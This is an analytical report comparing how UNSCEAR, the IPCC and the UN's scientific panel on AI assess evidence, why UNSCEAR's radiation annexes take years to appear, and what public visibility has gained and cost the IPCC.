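# Quiet, slow scientific assessment as a source of lasting authority: UNSCEAR, the IPCC and AI

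## What do UNSCEAR, the IPCC and the UN's AI panel do, and how do they differ?

In a scientific assessment, an appointed group of experts reviews existing research to inform governments, not to set policy. The experts gather the published studies and official data on a subject, judge which are sound, combine them where they can, and report how strong a conclusion the evidence supports. Governments tend to want such reviews for problems that cross borders, where one country has little reason to trust a review by another country's scientists.

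Three United Nations bodies assess the science on radiation, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) has worked since 1955 with a tiny staff and little press coverage, and its reports take years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is large and famous. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI panel) was created in August 2025. UNSCEAR has kept Washington and Moscow in the same committee for seventy years, perhaps because it has stayed quiet. Whether that is the reason, and whether a body on AI could safely work the same way, depends on differences between the three bodies that are easy to confuse with one another.

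UNSCEAR's recent evaluation of the public's exposure to radiation, summarised in its *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024), shows what an assessment involves. Fifty-seven experts from 20 countries reviewed the literature since 2007 and data from 61 governments and eight international and regional organisations. They estimated the average person's yearly dose from natural sources at about 3.0 millisieverts (a unit of dose that allows for the harm different kinds of radiation do to different organs), up from 2.4 in earlier reports. The committee noted that people were not necessarily receiving more radiation than before. Its methods had improved, and its radon estimates now covered more than 60 per cent of the world's population, compared with less than 40 per cent previously. The evaluation does not tell governments what dose to allow. Other organisations, such as the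 International Atomic Energy Agency, write the safety standards, drawing on UNSCEAR's findings.

### The three bodies

The UN General Assembly created UNSCEAR when fallout from nuclear weapons tests was alarming the public, and in 1973 asked it to consider the risks of ionising radiation (radiation energetic enough to strip electrons from atoms) from every source. Its members are states, which send scientists. It began with 15, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and Egypt. The Assembly has since enlarged it four times, to 31 members, with additions including China in 1986, Pakistan, Ukraine and four others in 2011, and Iran and three others in 2021. According to OIOS's *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors, the full committee meets once a year to take decisions, a bureau of five elected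 officers and three advisers keeps work going between meetings, and a permanent secretariat in Vienna, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has hosted since 1976, organises the rest. The committee's main products are annexes, each a full scientific report on one subject. It reports to the General Assembly, whose Fourth Committee debates the report and drafts a yearly resolution on it. In 2024 that resolution passed without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation*.

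UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) founded the IPCC, and the General Assembly endorsed their decision the same year. The IPCC describes its task as giving political leaders periodic assessments of climate change, its implications and its risks, and putting forward strategies for adapting to it and limiting it. Thousands of people contribute, and the experts who write the assessment reports are volunteers. The panel itself consists of 195 governments, whose delegates decide what the reports will cover and approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. The IPCC therefore answers to its own members, whereas UNSCEAR answers to the Assembly. Governments also pay for the IPCC directly. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts its operating budget at about $9 million a year, all from voluntary contributions.

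Membership means something different in the two bodies. Participation in the IPCC is open to every member of the UN or the WMO, as E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* explains, so the figure of 195 counts the governments that may take part, and fewer attend. IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026) counted 224 delegates from 90 member countries at the October 2025 session in Lima, which settled the outline of a report on carbon removal methods. UNSCEAR's 2024 session drew scientists from 30 of its 31 member states, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The scarcity of UNSCEAR seats may partly explain the higher turnout. The General Assembly invites countries onto the committee by name, and a government that has waited years for a seat has a reason to fill it.

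The UN AI panel's members are individuals, not states. The General Assembly established the panel by consensus and in February 2026 appointed 40 people, whom the Secretary-General had picked from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any nationality, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all governments. It may also issue thematic briefs, which are short papers on single subjects, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

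The UN AI panel's mandate is limited to the non-military domain. UNSCEAR also assesses military activity, where governments guard their data most closely. Its 2024 evaluation of public exposure covers nuclear weapons production and former test sites in the Marshall Islands, French Polynesia, New Mexico and Kazakhstan.

| | UNSCEAR | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 31 states, which send scientists | 195 states, which send government delegates | 40 individuals |
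| Staff | Eight posts, four of them vacant in March 2026 (OIOS) | A permanent secretariat; volunteer authors | Secretariat from the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO |
| Yearly budget | $1.19 million in 2025 from the UN regular budget, plus a small trust fund (OIOS) | About $9 million in voluntary contributions (Inside Climate News) | No figure in the United Nations FAQ |
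| Cycle | 16 years for public exposure (2008 report to 2024), 19 for cancer studies (2006 report to 2025) | Several years; reports of the current cycle planned through 2029 | One year |
| Scope | Levels, effects and risks of ionising radiation | Climate science, impacts, adaptation and mitigation | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Governments' role in approving text | National delegations of scientists approve each annex | Delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line | None |
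| Publicity sought | Closed sessions; press releases; a public booklet in 16 languages | Press office; pavilions at UN climate conferences | Yearly presentation at the Global Dialogue; website |

The IPCC's budget is seven or eight times UNSCEAR's, and neither figure includes the unpaid work of outside scientists. UNSCEAR is funded from the UN's regular budget, to which every member state must contribute, while contributions to the IPCC are voluntary. Neither arrangement has proved secure. A hiring freeze across the UN Secretariat helped to leave half of UNSCEAR's posts empty. IPCC's *Fundraising for TRF* (2026) records that the panel has frozen a vacant junior post to save money. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers environmental talks, reported from the panel's March 2026 session that spending was running ahead of contributions. Since the much better-known IPCC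 is also short of money, obscurity is unlikely to be the whole reason for UNSCEAR's poverty.

Publicity is the hardest item to compare. A body's profile is how much attention it seeks and gets from the press, the public and senior politicians, and the two can differ. UNSCEAR's outreach strategy for 2025–2029 lists the media and the general public among its audiences, yet UNSCEAR (2025) announced that year's session as a closed meeting, by invitation only. Counting the articles that name each of the three bodies in one news archive, over the same years, would compare the attention they get. Lists of booklets and press offices show only the attention they seek. Attendance is easy to count but is a poor measure of publicity. About 180 scientists came to UNSCEAR's 2024 session and 323 people to the IPCC's in Lima, less than twice as many, although the IPCC is far better known.

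### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

An assessment can be scientifically excellent and still have no influence. David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, in their research on global environmental assessments, proposed that an assessment's influence depends on whether its intended users judge it credible, legitimate and salient. Users find it credible if they think the science is sound, legitimate if they think the process was fair and considered differing interests and views, and salient if they think the findings bear on a decision they face. Different users can judge the same report differently, so a radiation physicist may find it satisfactory in all three respects while a family living near a test site thinks it was rigged.

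UNSCEAR's credibility rests on large expert groups, critical reviewers and formal criteria for the quality of studies. Its legitimacy is mixed. Governments that distrust each other all have scientists on the committee, but 162 of the UN's 193 member states have no seat, and *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes its early outlook as dominated by the Global North. Its salience depends largely on the reader. UNSCEAR produces exactly what an agency writing radiation standards needs, but a minister choosing between nuclear power and gas also needs to know the costs and benefits, which the committee's mandate leaves out.

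Improving an assessment's relevance, credibility or legitimacy often damages one of the other two, as Cash and colleagues also noted. For example, governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which gives them a stake in it and makes it more legitimate to them. But as Velasco and colleagues point out, this also slows the work and brings political bargaining into a scientific text, which some readers will count against its credibility. The General Assembly chose a different trade-off for the AI panel. A yearly report is more likely to be relevant to a fast-moving subject, but it leaves less time for checking. The UN does not review or approve the findings, which protects the panel's independence but also means that no government has endorsed them.

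### Four claims about quiet assessment

The idea that UNSCEAR has lasted because it works quietly and slowly contains at least four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

- **Cooperation:** a low profile keeps rival governments working together. The reasoning is that a delegate can give way on a technical point more easily when nobody at home is watching. But rivals might cooperate for duller reasons, for instance because the subject is technical and the text binds no one.
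- **Protection:** a low profile protects the body itself. Politicians seldom campaign against a committee that voters have never heard of. They seldom campaign for one either, and that matters when posts stand empty. Staff shortages were among the problems that led UNSCEAR to postpone the session it had planned for May 2026, according to OIOS.
- **Influence:** a low profile reduces a body's effect on decisions. This would be the cost of quiet work, and its size depends on the audience. Specialists who set dose limits will find an UNSCEAR annex without any help from a newspaper, while a parliament or a worried public may not.
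- **Rigour:** slow work is the price of careful work. Publicity hardly enters into this one. What matters is how the years are spent. UNSCEAR's secretariat gave the auditors several reasons for recent delays: experts needed more time with complex data, the committee was late with its own contributions, and there were too few staff. Only the time spent on the data buys any rigour.

In Cash and colleagues' terms, the cooperation claim is mostly about legitimacy and the rigour claim is mostly about credibility. Influence requires both, as well as salience. The protection claim is about durability, a body's ability to keep its mandate, members, staff and standing over decades, which their scheme does not directly measure. A committee could last for decades with little influence, or be influential for a few years and then lose its funding.

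### Features that happen to coincide

UNSCEAR has a low profile, but it is also slow, small and narrow in scope, and the IPCC differs from it in most of these ways. If UNSCEAR does hold rivals together better, the cause might be its obscurity. It might also be its size, since 31 delegations can settle a dispute more easily than 195, or its subject, since an estimate of the dose from radon threatens fewer industries than an estimate of the harm from burning coal. Comparing these two bodies alone cannot isolate the effect of any one feature.

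Like UNSCEAR, the IPCC takes years to complete a full assessment. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* reports that its member governments left their March 2026 session without agreeing on a timeline for the next one. Slowness is therefore unlikely to explain why the two bodies have fared differently.

The same history also supports explanations unrelated to publicity. Velasco and colleagues attribute UNSCEAR's lasting authority to its direct creation by the General Assembly, its clear reporting line, its stable funding from the regular budget, and the separation of assessment from regulation. A body with all of these features could in principle be as famous as the IPCC. Their short policy brief doesn't test rival explanations, however, and its description of the funding as stable is hard to reconcile with what the auditors found a few months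 later.

The AI panel adds a third combination of traits, being small, fast and broad, with prominent people in front. But its members took up their posts in February 2026, so it has no record of durability to compare. Changes within a single body are more useful. UNSCEAR doubled its membership without becoming well known, which weakens the case for linking its profile to its size. It also reported on the accidents at Chornobyl and Fukushima under much the same mandate and procedures that it applies to radon. Public interest in those accidents was intense, so attention rose while much else about the committee stayed the same.

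## How long does UNSCEAR take to produce a report?

A routine UNSCEAR annex now takes about five or six years from the session where the committee agrees to write it to the session where the committee approves it. The full text is published a year or two later. Roughly half of the total time is planned from the start, and the rest comes from overruns and slow publication. The committee has worked faster after nuclear accidents, but never fast enough to inform decisions about evacuation.

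### From a subject to a published annex

The committee chooses its subjects years ahead, in a five-year programme of work that it reviews at every annual session. Since 2018 an ad hoc working group on effects and mechanisms has followed new research between sessions and helped to draw up the programme. In 2024, according to UNSCEAR, the group reported on three possible subjects: radiation in wildlife and ecosystems, exposure before birth, and effects on ageing and lifespan. The committee called the wildlife review urgent and asked the group how far the other two could fit into a broader review of non-cancer effects already in the programme. The choice depends partly on whether the science has advanced and partly on whether the secretariat can support another project, and lately the secretariat's capacity has mattered more. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2025)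 shows that a year later the committee put off until 2026 the question of when the wildlife review could start.

A subject then needs a project plan with a timetable. The committee agreed in 2020 to review circulatory disease, which affects the heart and blood vessels. It endorsed the plan at its next session, and the experts began work in 2021. The committee could catch an over-ambitious timetable when it considers the plan, but its record is poor. All four annexes it approved in 2024 and 2025 missed their target dates.

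The secretariat collects nominations for an expert group. Recent groups have had 20 to 57 members, including two to five critical reviewers. The committee considers the reviewers' comments on the draft along with those of its own members. Scientists from countries without a seat on the committee can take part, as Italian and Dutch scientists are doing in the review of the nervous system. Bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) send observers. The number of countries represented varies a good deal. The public exposure group drew on 20, but the cancer group's 27 experts came from only eight.

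The experts next search the literature for relevant research published since the last annex on the subject and judge its quality. For studies of disease in human populations, they use principles and criteria that the committee set out in its 2017 report. Then they try to combine the remaining results, which is hard because the studies differ so much. In the circulatory review, the experts took 61 results from 47 studies and sorted them into four sets with similar patterns of risk: workers exposed over long periods, those workers together with people exposed through their surroundings, adults treated with radiotherapy, and patients treated as children. Within a set, they plotted each study's risk estimate against the average dose its subjects had received, and fitted a line. Among the workers, the risk of ischaemic heart disease (too little blood reaching the heart) rose by about 14 per cent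 for each gray, the unit for the radiation energy that tissue absorbs. That figure depended on a single group of workers, from the Mayak nuclear plant in Russia, a dependence that a shorter review might have missed.

An annex on exposure needs different evidence, much of it held in government files. The committee sends states a questionnaire, and national contact persons gather the answers. The experts on public exposure used answers submitted up to December 2023, three years after the work began.

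The full committee sees the work once a year, for a week. In 2022 it discussed a progress report on circulatory disease. In 2023 it looked at the first results of the literature review, commented on the range of topics and endorsed a structure. The first full draft came in 2024. The experts had found the data too varied to support projections of lifetime risk, and the committee accepted that they would not attempt any. It also asked them to add research published up to the end of 2023. In 2025 the members went through the remaining comments and approved the annex. Instead of lifetime projections, the annex estimates what share of cases among exposed people is due to radiation. At doses below 0.1 gray the committee put that share under 5 per cent.

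The annual scrutiny does affect what the annexes contain. The experts on second cancers, which are new cancers in people who had radiotherapy for an earlier one, revised their technical text substantially after receiving comments. But because UNSCEAR meets only once a year, a draft that misses one session by a month may have to wait eleven months for the next.

UNSCEAR approves the annex, subject to changes agreed at the session, and a summary of the annex's findings for the General Assembly. The secretariat then edits and publishes the annex.

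### Five recent annexes

| Subject | Agreed | Work began | Target for completion (OIOS) | Approved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cancers after radiotherapy | 2019 | After the 2019 session | 2022 | May 2024 | June 2025 |
| Public exposure | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 | May 2024 | Between late 2025 and February 2026 |
| Cancer epidemiology | 2019 | 2019 | 2023 | June 2025 | Still unpublished on 31 March 2026 |
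| Circulatory disease | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 | Still unpublished on 31 March 2026 |
| Nervous system | 2020 | April 2023 | 2027, now 2029 | – | – |

The second-cancer annex took six years from agreement to publication. The plan allowed three years, the work overran by two, and publication took one more. OIOS reports delays of one or two years for each of the four approved annexes, but it counted only up to approval, so its figures exclude the further wait for publication.

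The nervous system review has gone worst. The committee agreed to it in November 2020 on condition that resources became available, but work didn't begin until April 2023, according to the UN Information Service. At that year's session, the committee expected to approve the annex in 2027. In June 2025 the experts reported that the literature search needed more time and effort, and the committee gave them another two years. The UN General Assembly's *Effects of Atomic Radiation* (2025), its yearly resolution on the committee, acknowledges the new date of 2029. If the committee meets that date, it will approve the annex nine years after agreeing to write it.

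Even nine years is short compared with the cycle, the time between one full assessment of a subject and the next. The 2025 cancer annex updates one from the committee's 2006 report, but the committee didn't agree to the update until 2019, so nobody was writing it for 13 of those 19 years. The gap was similar for public exposure, which had an annex in the 2008 report that the committee agreed to update in 2019. Starting updates sooner would shorten these cycles much more than drafting them faster.

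A long cycle matters less when the findings change little between reports, as happened in cancer epidemiology. The 2006 report found sufficient evidence linking radiation to 14 cancer outcomes, and in 2025 the committee confirmed all 14. Of the 13 cancer sites where the evidence had been unclear, it upgraded only the ovary. It also kept its main risk estimate, which is that if 10,000 people each receive 0.1 gray, 30 to 80 of them will die of solid cancers in addition to the 700 to 1,700 who would have died of them anyway. (For X-rays or gamma rays to the whole body, 0.1 gray is about what the average person gets from natural sources in 33 years.) A regulator who relied on the 2006 findings until 2025 would not have been far wrong. However, the evidence for harm below 0.1 gray became stronger, at least in some settings, and regulators do most of their work in that range.

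The years between annexes on circulatory disease, however, may have delayed information that users would have wanted. The committee found that the risk of cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, rose by about 39 per cent per gray among exposed workers. The estimate stayed stable as the experts narrowed the range of doses from 0.5 gray to 0.05. Earlier assessments had no result this detailed. Circulatory disease is so common that even a small relative increase could affect many people.

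### Findings first, evidence later

The committee announces its conclusions quickly. It approved the annexes on second cancers and public exposure at the session that ended on 24 May 2024, and the UN Information Service issued a press release the same day. The committee's chair, Sarah Baatout, said in the release that the risk of a second cancer from radiotherapy was very low and urged patients not to hesitate over treatment. The summary for the General Assembly followed on 5 July.

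The evidence took much longer to publish. In a letter of 7 May 2025, the committee's bureau told UNEP that the secretariat was still editing both annexes and hoped to publish them within a year of approval, as the Assembly had asked. The second-cancer annex came out in June, 13 months after approval. The publication date of the public exposure annex is less clear, as OIOS gives only the year 2025. The UN's online library dates the first volume of the committee's 2024 report, which contains UNSCEAR's *Deliberations of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2025), to December 2025. The Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency (ARPANSA), one of whose scientists was a lead writer, announced the annex on 25 February 2026 in *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026). The annex therefore probably came out 19 to 21 months after approval.

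During those months a government could cite the new worldwide average dose, but an outside scientist could not check the full calculation behind it. This hardly matters to most users, who either trust the committee or don't, but it matters more to the organisations that write safety standards. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly said it looked forward to prompt publication of the two annexes approved that June, because other international organisations rely on the results. It again asked the secretariat to try to publish within 12 months.

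UNSCEAR has published late before. The first volume of its 2006 report came out in 2008, and the first volume of its 2008 report came out in 2010. The committee had become faster before the recent delays, publishing its 2016, 2017 and 2019 reports within about a year each.

Slow publication also means the evidence is older when a report comes out. The circulatory annex included no new research after the end of 2023, which was 18 months before the annex was approved and 27 months before the auditors found it still unpublished. Two years of missing papers will seldom overturn a conclusion in this field, because its main findings come from following people for decades.

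### Chornobyl and Fukushima

The accidents at Chornobyl in April 1986 and Fukushima in March 2011 gave the committee work it had not planned.

| | Chornobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| First findings | 1988: doses to the public and early injuries (2 years) | May 2012: interim findings (14 months) |
| Full report | 2000: exposures and health effects (14 years) | October 2013: findings to the General Assembly; April 2014: full annex (3 years) |
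| Updates | 2011: annex to the 2008 report; 2018: paper on thyroid cancer | 2015–2017: short papers; March 2021: new annex (10 years) |

The two full reports answered different questions, so the drop from 14 years to three doesn't necessarily mean the committee got faster. In its 1988 report the committee could estimate doses across Europe, because many countries had measured the fallout, and describe the injuries of the plant workers and firefighters. It could not say how many children who had drunk contaminated milk would develop thyroid cancer, because hardly any had done so yet, and more staff or money would not have changed that. In 1992, doctors in Belarus described a sharp rise. Among people exposed as children, the committee counted about 1,800 cases in its 2000 report, more than 6,000 in its 2008 report and about 19,000 in its 2018 paper. Radiation explains only some of the later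 cases, because thyroid cancer also becomes more common with age and doctors had become better at finding it.

The full Fukushima report came early enough that it was mostly about doses, with a forecast of the health effects. The committee decided in May 2011, two months after the accident, to assess it once enough information was available. More than 80 experts took part. They presented interim findings at the 2012 session, the committee approved the report at the 2013 session, and the annex came out ten months later. The committee used its ordinary procedure but finished in about half the time the second-cancer annex took. The project did not have to wait for a start date, it covered one accident instead of two decades of world literature, and governments badly wanted the answer. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, but the speed shows that UNSCEAR's method does not always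 require six years.

The updates were less hurried. The committee published its revised Fukushima annex in March 2021, and the UN Information Service announced a four-day mission to present it in Japan in July 2022. In 2025, Ukraine proposed to prepare a white paper for the fortieth anniversary of the Chornobyl accident. Such a paper could be quick, but it would not carry the committee's approval. The committee's chair invited members to lend experts but stressed that the paper would not be an UNSCEAR publication.

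WHO assessed Fukushima at the same time as UNSCEAR but worked faster. It published preliminary dose estimates in May 2012, in the same week that UNSCEAR gave its interim findings. Its assessment of the health risks followed in February 2013, more than a year before UNSCEAR's full annex. To work this quickly, WHO's experts used data only up to September 2011 and filled the gaps with cautious assumptions. They assumed, for example, that people in some of the most contaminated districts had stayed there for four months, and that residents of Fukushima prefecture had eaten only local food.

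These assumptions pushed the estimates up. WHO estimated a thyroid dose of 100 to 200 millisieverts for infants in Namie, one of the worst-affected towns. In its 2014 annex, UNSCEAR put the average for infants in the evacuated districts at up to about 80 milligrays, and in 2021 it lowered this to about 30. (For this kind of radiation, the two units are numerically equal.) The figures describe slightly different groups, so the comparison is rough, but each slower estimate was well below the one before.

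WHO's experts wanted to avoid understating the danger, and their early figures erred on the high side. High estimates are a reasonable basis for deciding whom to examine, but a worse one for a family deciding whether to go home. On the larger question of cancer in the general population, neither WHO nor UNSCEAR expected a detectable rise. UNSCEAR took a year or more longer and produced more realistic dose estimates, but it reached the same conclusion. Both reports came far too late for the first decisions about evacuation and food, which the Japanese authorities had to make within days.

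### What causes the delays

Rigour accounts for part of the time. UNSCEAR told the General Assembly in 2024 that its work needed more resources than before because there was ever more literature to cover and because it had adopted more formal methods of evaluation. Both reasons are plausible, though the formal methods are a choice. If the committee judged studies less systematically, it would finish sooner, but its critics would find more to attack. Rigour also explains some of the overrun, since the secretariat says experts needed extra time for complex data. But the planned three or four years also include the months in which a finished draft waits for the next session.

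Waiting for data is a separate cause of delay, mainly for the annexes on exposure. The committee cannot make governments answer its questionnaires, and the 61 replies it received on public exposure represent under a third of the UN's membership. UNSCEAR has since built a network of 197 contacts in 113 states and consulted them on the questionnaires. Its next survey, on medical exposure, is to run in two phases from 2026, collecting basic figures first and detailed doses later. The experts would not begin their evaluation until 2027, after most of a year of data collection.

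Nobody can shorten the wait for disease to appear, however quickly UNSCEAR publishes its annexes. By the time researchers can measure the harm from a technique, hospitals may have stopped using it. In the studies of breast cancer survivors that the circulatory group examined, radiation accounted for 35 to 45 per cent of the ischaemic heart disease, but most of those women were treated before 2000, and modern radiotherapy delivers less radiation to the heart.

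The pandemic slowed the cancer annex, as the committee recorded at the time, but it cannot explain much of the later delays. The two annexes approved in May 2024 were slow to appear even though travel and meetings had long been back to normal. The nervous system experts started in April 2023 and asked for their two extra years in 2025.

Staff shortages best explain the recent delays, because they both keep projects from starting and slow publication. In 2024 the committee reported that three evaluations planned for 2020–2024 had not begun because the secretariat lacked resources. In its letter of May 2025, the bureau wrote that only four staff were in post, one of them on long-term sick leave. The team was preparing six documents for the June session, including two long annexes for approval, while also editing the previous year's two annexes. The bureau was asking for money and so had reason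 to exaggerate, but OIOS, which had no such interest, also found that staff shortages had contributed to the delays.

The committee bears some of the blame if the secretariat is right that the committee's contributions came late. But OIOS also found that the secretariat met all its own performance targets in 2024 and 2025, while the evaluations ran a year or two behind. The targets covered submitting final and progress reports and preparing meeting notes, all of which a secretariat can do on time without an annex coming out any sooner.

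Neither OIOS nor the committee has estimated how many months each cause adds, and the causes overlap. Formal methods take more staff time, so a vacancy now delays a report more than it would have twenty years ago. But the experts have finished their analysis by the time the committee approves a report, so the 13 months after approval for second cancers and the 19 to 21 for public exposure added little or no scientific rigour.

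The shortage could matter most in an emergency. The General Assembly encourages UNSCEAR to be ready for unplanned work, for instance after a nuclear accident, including one during military operations. In 2025 the committee warned that uncertainty over its staff threatened its ability to be ready for such work.

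## What has high visibility given the IPCC, and what has it cost?

Like UNSCEAR, the IPCC takes years over an assessment, but hundreds of journalists follow the launch. This attention has made the panel's findings part of public debate, and it once turned a mistake in a single paragraph into an international scandal. The attention has much less to do with the panel's latest trouble, a dispute between governments that nearly stopped its spending at the end of 2026.

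### How the IPCC makes a report

In each assessment cycle, the IPCC's three working groups write separate reports. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III covers how to limit climate change. A shorter synthesis report then combines their findings. The latest completed cycle, the sixth, lasted from 2015 to 2023.

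*Preparing Reports*, from the IPCC, explains that a report begins with an outline and that governments, observer organisations and the bureau (the panel's elected leadership) nominate experts for a scoping meeting. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and they settle the scope, schedule and budget. The leaders of each working group then pick the authors. For the sixth assessment they chose 743 authors and review editors from about 2,827 nominations, according to the IPCC (2024). The IPCC reports that 63 per cent of Working Group I authors were new to the process and that 41 per cent of the selected experts came from developing countries or economies in transition.

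IPCC authors write two full drafts. Any interested expert may comment on the first. Experts and governments both comment on the second, and on a draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments then send a last round of written comments on the summary alone. The authors must answer in writing every comment on the first two drafts, and the panel publishes the comments and answers with the finished report. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the sixth assessment.

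| | First draft (experts) | Second draft (experts and governments) | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I: physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Working Group II: impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Working Group III: mitigation | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis report | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |

The working groups' first two drafts receive 250 comments for every author and review editor. UNSCEAR appoints only a handful of critical reviewers for each annex. Fame presumably helps the IPCC attract so many unpaid reviewers, but their comments create a great deal of work. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), between the fourth and sixth assessments the number of comments rose by more than 260 per cent and the climate literature by more than 500 per cent.

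Even so, the evidence is fairly recent when a report comes out. For the sixth assessment, the panel accepted studies until one to three months before the authors completed the final draft. It released Working Group I's report in August 2021, the same month governments approved the summary. UNSCEAR has recently taken more than a year to release a report after approving it.

Delegates must approve each line of the summary by consensus (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*), so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary as a whole and cannot edit them. The IPCC's authors judge whether each proposed change to the summary fits those chapters (Hughes, 2024, *The Politics of Approval*). An approval session lasts about a week. Discussions often run through the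 night, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

### Famous before it had a press office

The IPCC made little effort to become well known in its first two decades. Through its fourth assessment, in 2007, it issued no press releases of its own about its reports, because some governments would have thought it improper to highlight some findings over others.

The timing of the reports did more for the panel's profile. After the first assessment, in 1990, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The second assessment came out before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for rich countries, and the fifth before the Paris Agreement of 2015. In 2007 the panel shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, the former US vice-president, whose documentary on global warming had come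 out the year before. The panel's secretariat employed one communications specialist when the fifth assessment cycle began in 2008.

The IPCC now has a small professional communications operation. By 2021 the secretariat had four specialists, one of them temporary, and the working groups had hired their own. They give reporters material in advance under embargo, train authors for interviews, rehearse press conferences and run a pavilion at the UN's yearly climate conferences. The panel does not campaign, and its staff cannot paraphrase the reports very freely because governments and scientists may object to wording they have not approved.

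The new approach had its biggest success with a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. Ninety-one authors from 40 countries assessed 6,000 studies and answered 42,001 comments, according to *IPCC made easy* (2023), a guide by the German climate service centre GERICS. The panel launched the report on 8 October 2018, two months before that year's climate conference in Katowice, Poland. While practising for interviews, the authors worked out the simple message that every bit of warming matters, every year matters and every choice matters. This message spread much further than the sentences governments had approved, although no government had approved it line by line.

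The report described how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C, and newspapers turned this into a warning that the world had twelve years left. Warren Pearce and August Lindemer treat this slogan as a communication dilemma in their chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022). The panel might seem to be playing down the danger if it corrected the slogan, but if it kept quiet, people would go on attributing to it a deadline it had not set.

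### What the attention gained

Hughes brings together several studies of how particular IPCC findings were used in treaty negotiations. In one, Bård Lahn and Göran Sundqvist traced a figure from Working Group III's 2007 report that became known as the Bali Box. It showed how rich and poor countries might share the burden of cutting emissions. Negotiators at the Bali climate conference that year argued at length over the numbers it supplied, though they eventually rejected the approach.

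In other cases the politics came before the science. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol made controversial decisions about counting the carbon that forests absorb, then asked the IPCC to assess the subject. Fogel (2005) found that the resulting report gave a scientific basis and a method to policies that governments had settled on for political and economic reasons. Similarly, few scientists had studied the 1.5°C limit before the Paris Agreement, as Jasmine Livingston and Markku Rummukainen showed, and the IPCC's report on it made it a standard subject of research and negotiation.

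The negotiators did not need newspapers to learn of these findings, because they had either asked for the assessment or attended the sessions that approved it. A little-known panel with the same formal link to the treaty might have had much of the same influence. Publicity seems to have mattered more outside the negotiations. When the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg appeared before the US House of Representatives in September 2019, she submitted the 1.5°C report instead of a statement of her own. The two kinds of influence can also reinforce each other. In Katowice, the European Union and its allies used the much-publicised report to push for stronger rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement.

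The evidence on national policy is thinner. Many countries, including the US in its National Climate Assessment, use IPCC reports in their own climate assessments, according to *The IPCC* (2008, last updated 2018), a guide by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. That shows that government scientists rely on the panel, but they would probably do so even if it were obscure, much as radiation agencies rely on UNSCEAR.

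### The crisis of 2009 and 2010

In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, hackers published emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Several of the scientists involved had worked on IPCC reports, and critics said the emails showed them manipulating data. Over the next few months, people found real errors in the IPCC's fourth assessment. One paragraph, in a volume of more than 900 pages, gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, which is far too soon. Another passage put 55 per cent of the Netherlands below sea level, when the correct figure was 26 per cent.

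The glacier claim had passed every round of review and went uncorrected for more than two years. The panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, made matters worse by attacking the critics before he admitted the mistake. His staff could do little to help, because the panel had always left its press work to UNEP and WMO.

In spring 2010 the UN asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its report that August, the council praised the panel as a "significant social innovation" but found that it was too secretive about how it chose authors, reviewers and sources, was too reluctant to release data, and had no communications strategy. The council also judged that the panel's management had not kept up with public expectations. In 2011 the panel set up an executive committee to deal with urgent problems between sessions and began work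 on a communications strategy. It also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and new rules for checking sources and correcting errors.

Publicity made the crisis much more damaging, because hardly anyone would have cared about the emails if they had concerned an obscure committee. But publicity did not cause the mistakes in the report, and it did get them corrected. An equally bad paragraph in an UNSCEAR annex might go uncorrected until the next annex on the subject, many years later.

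Later events also suggest that a famous panel can avoid repeated scandals. The 2018 report drew enormous coverage, and Working Group I's report of August 2021 drew more than any previous IPCC report. Yet by 2021, according to its communications staff, the panel had used its new rapid-response procedure only to deal with leaked drafts. In 2009 the panel was famous but not ready for the scrutiny, and it could have prepared with modest resources.

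### Does consensus make the IPCC too cautious?

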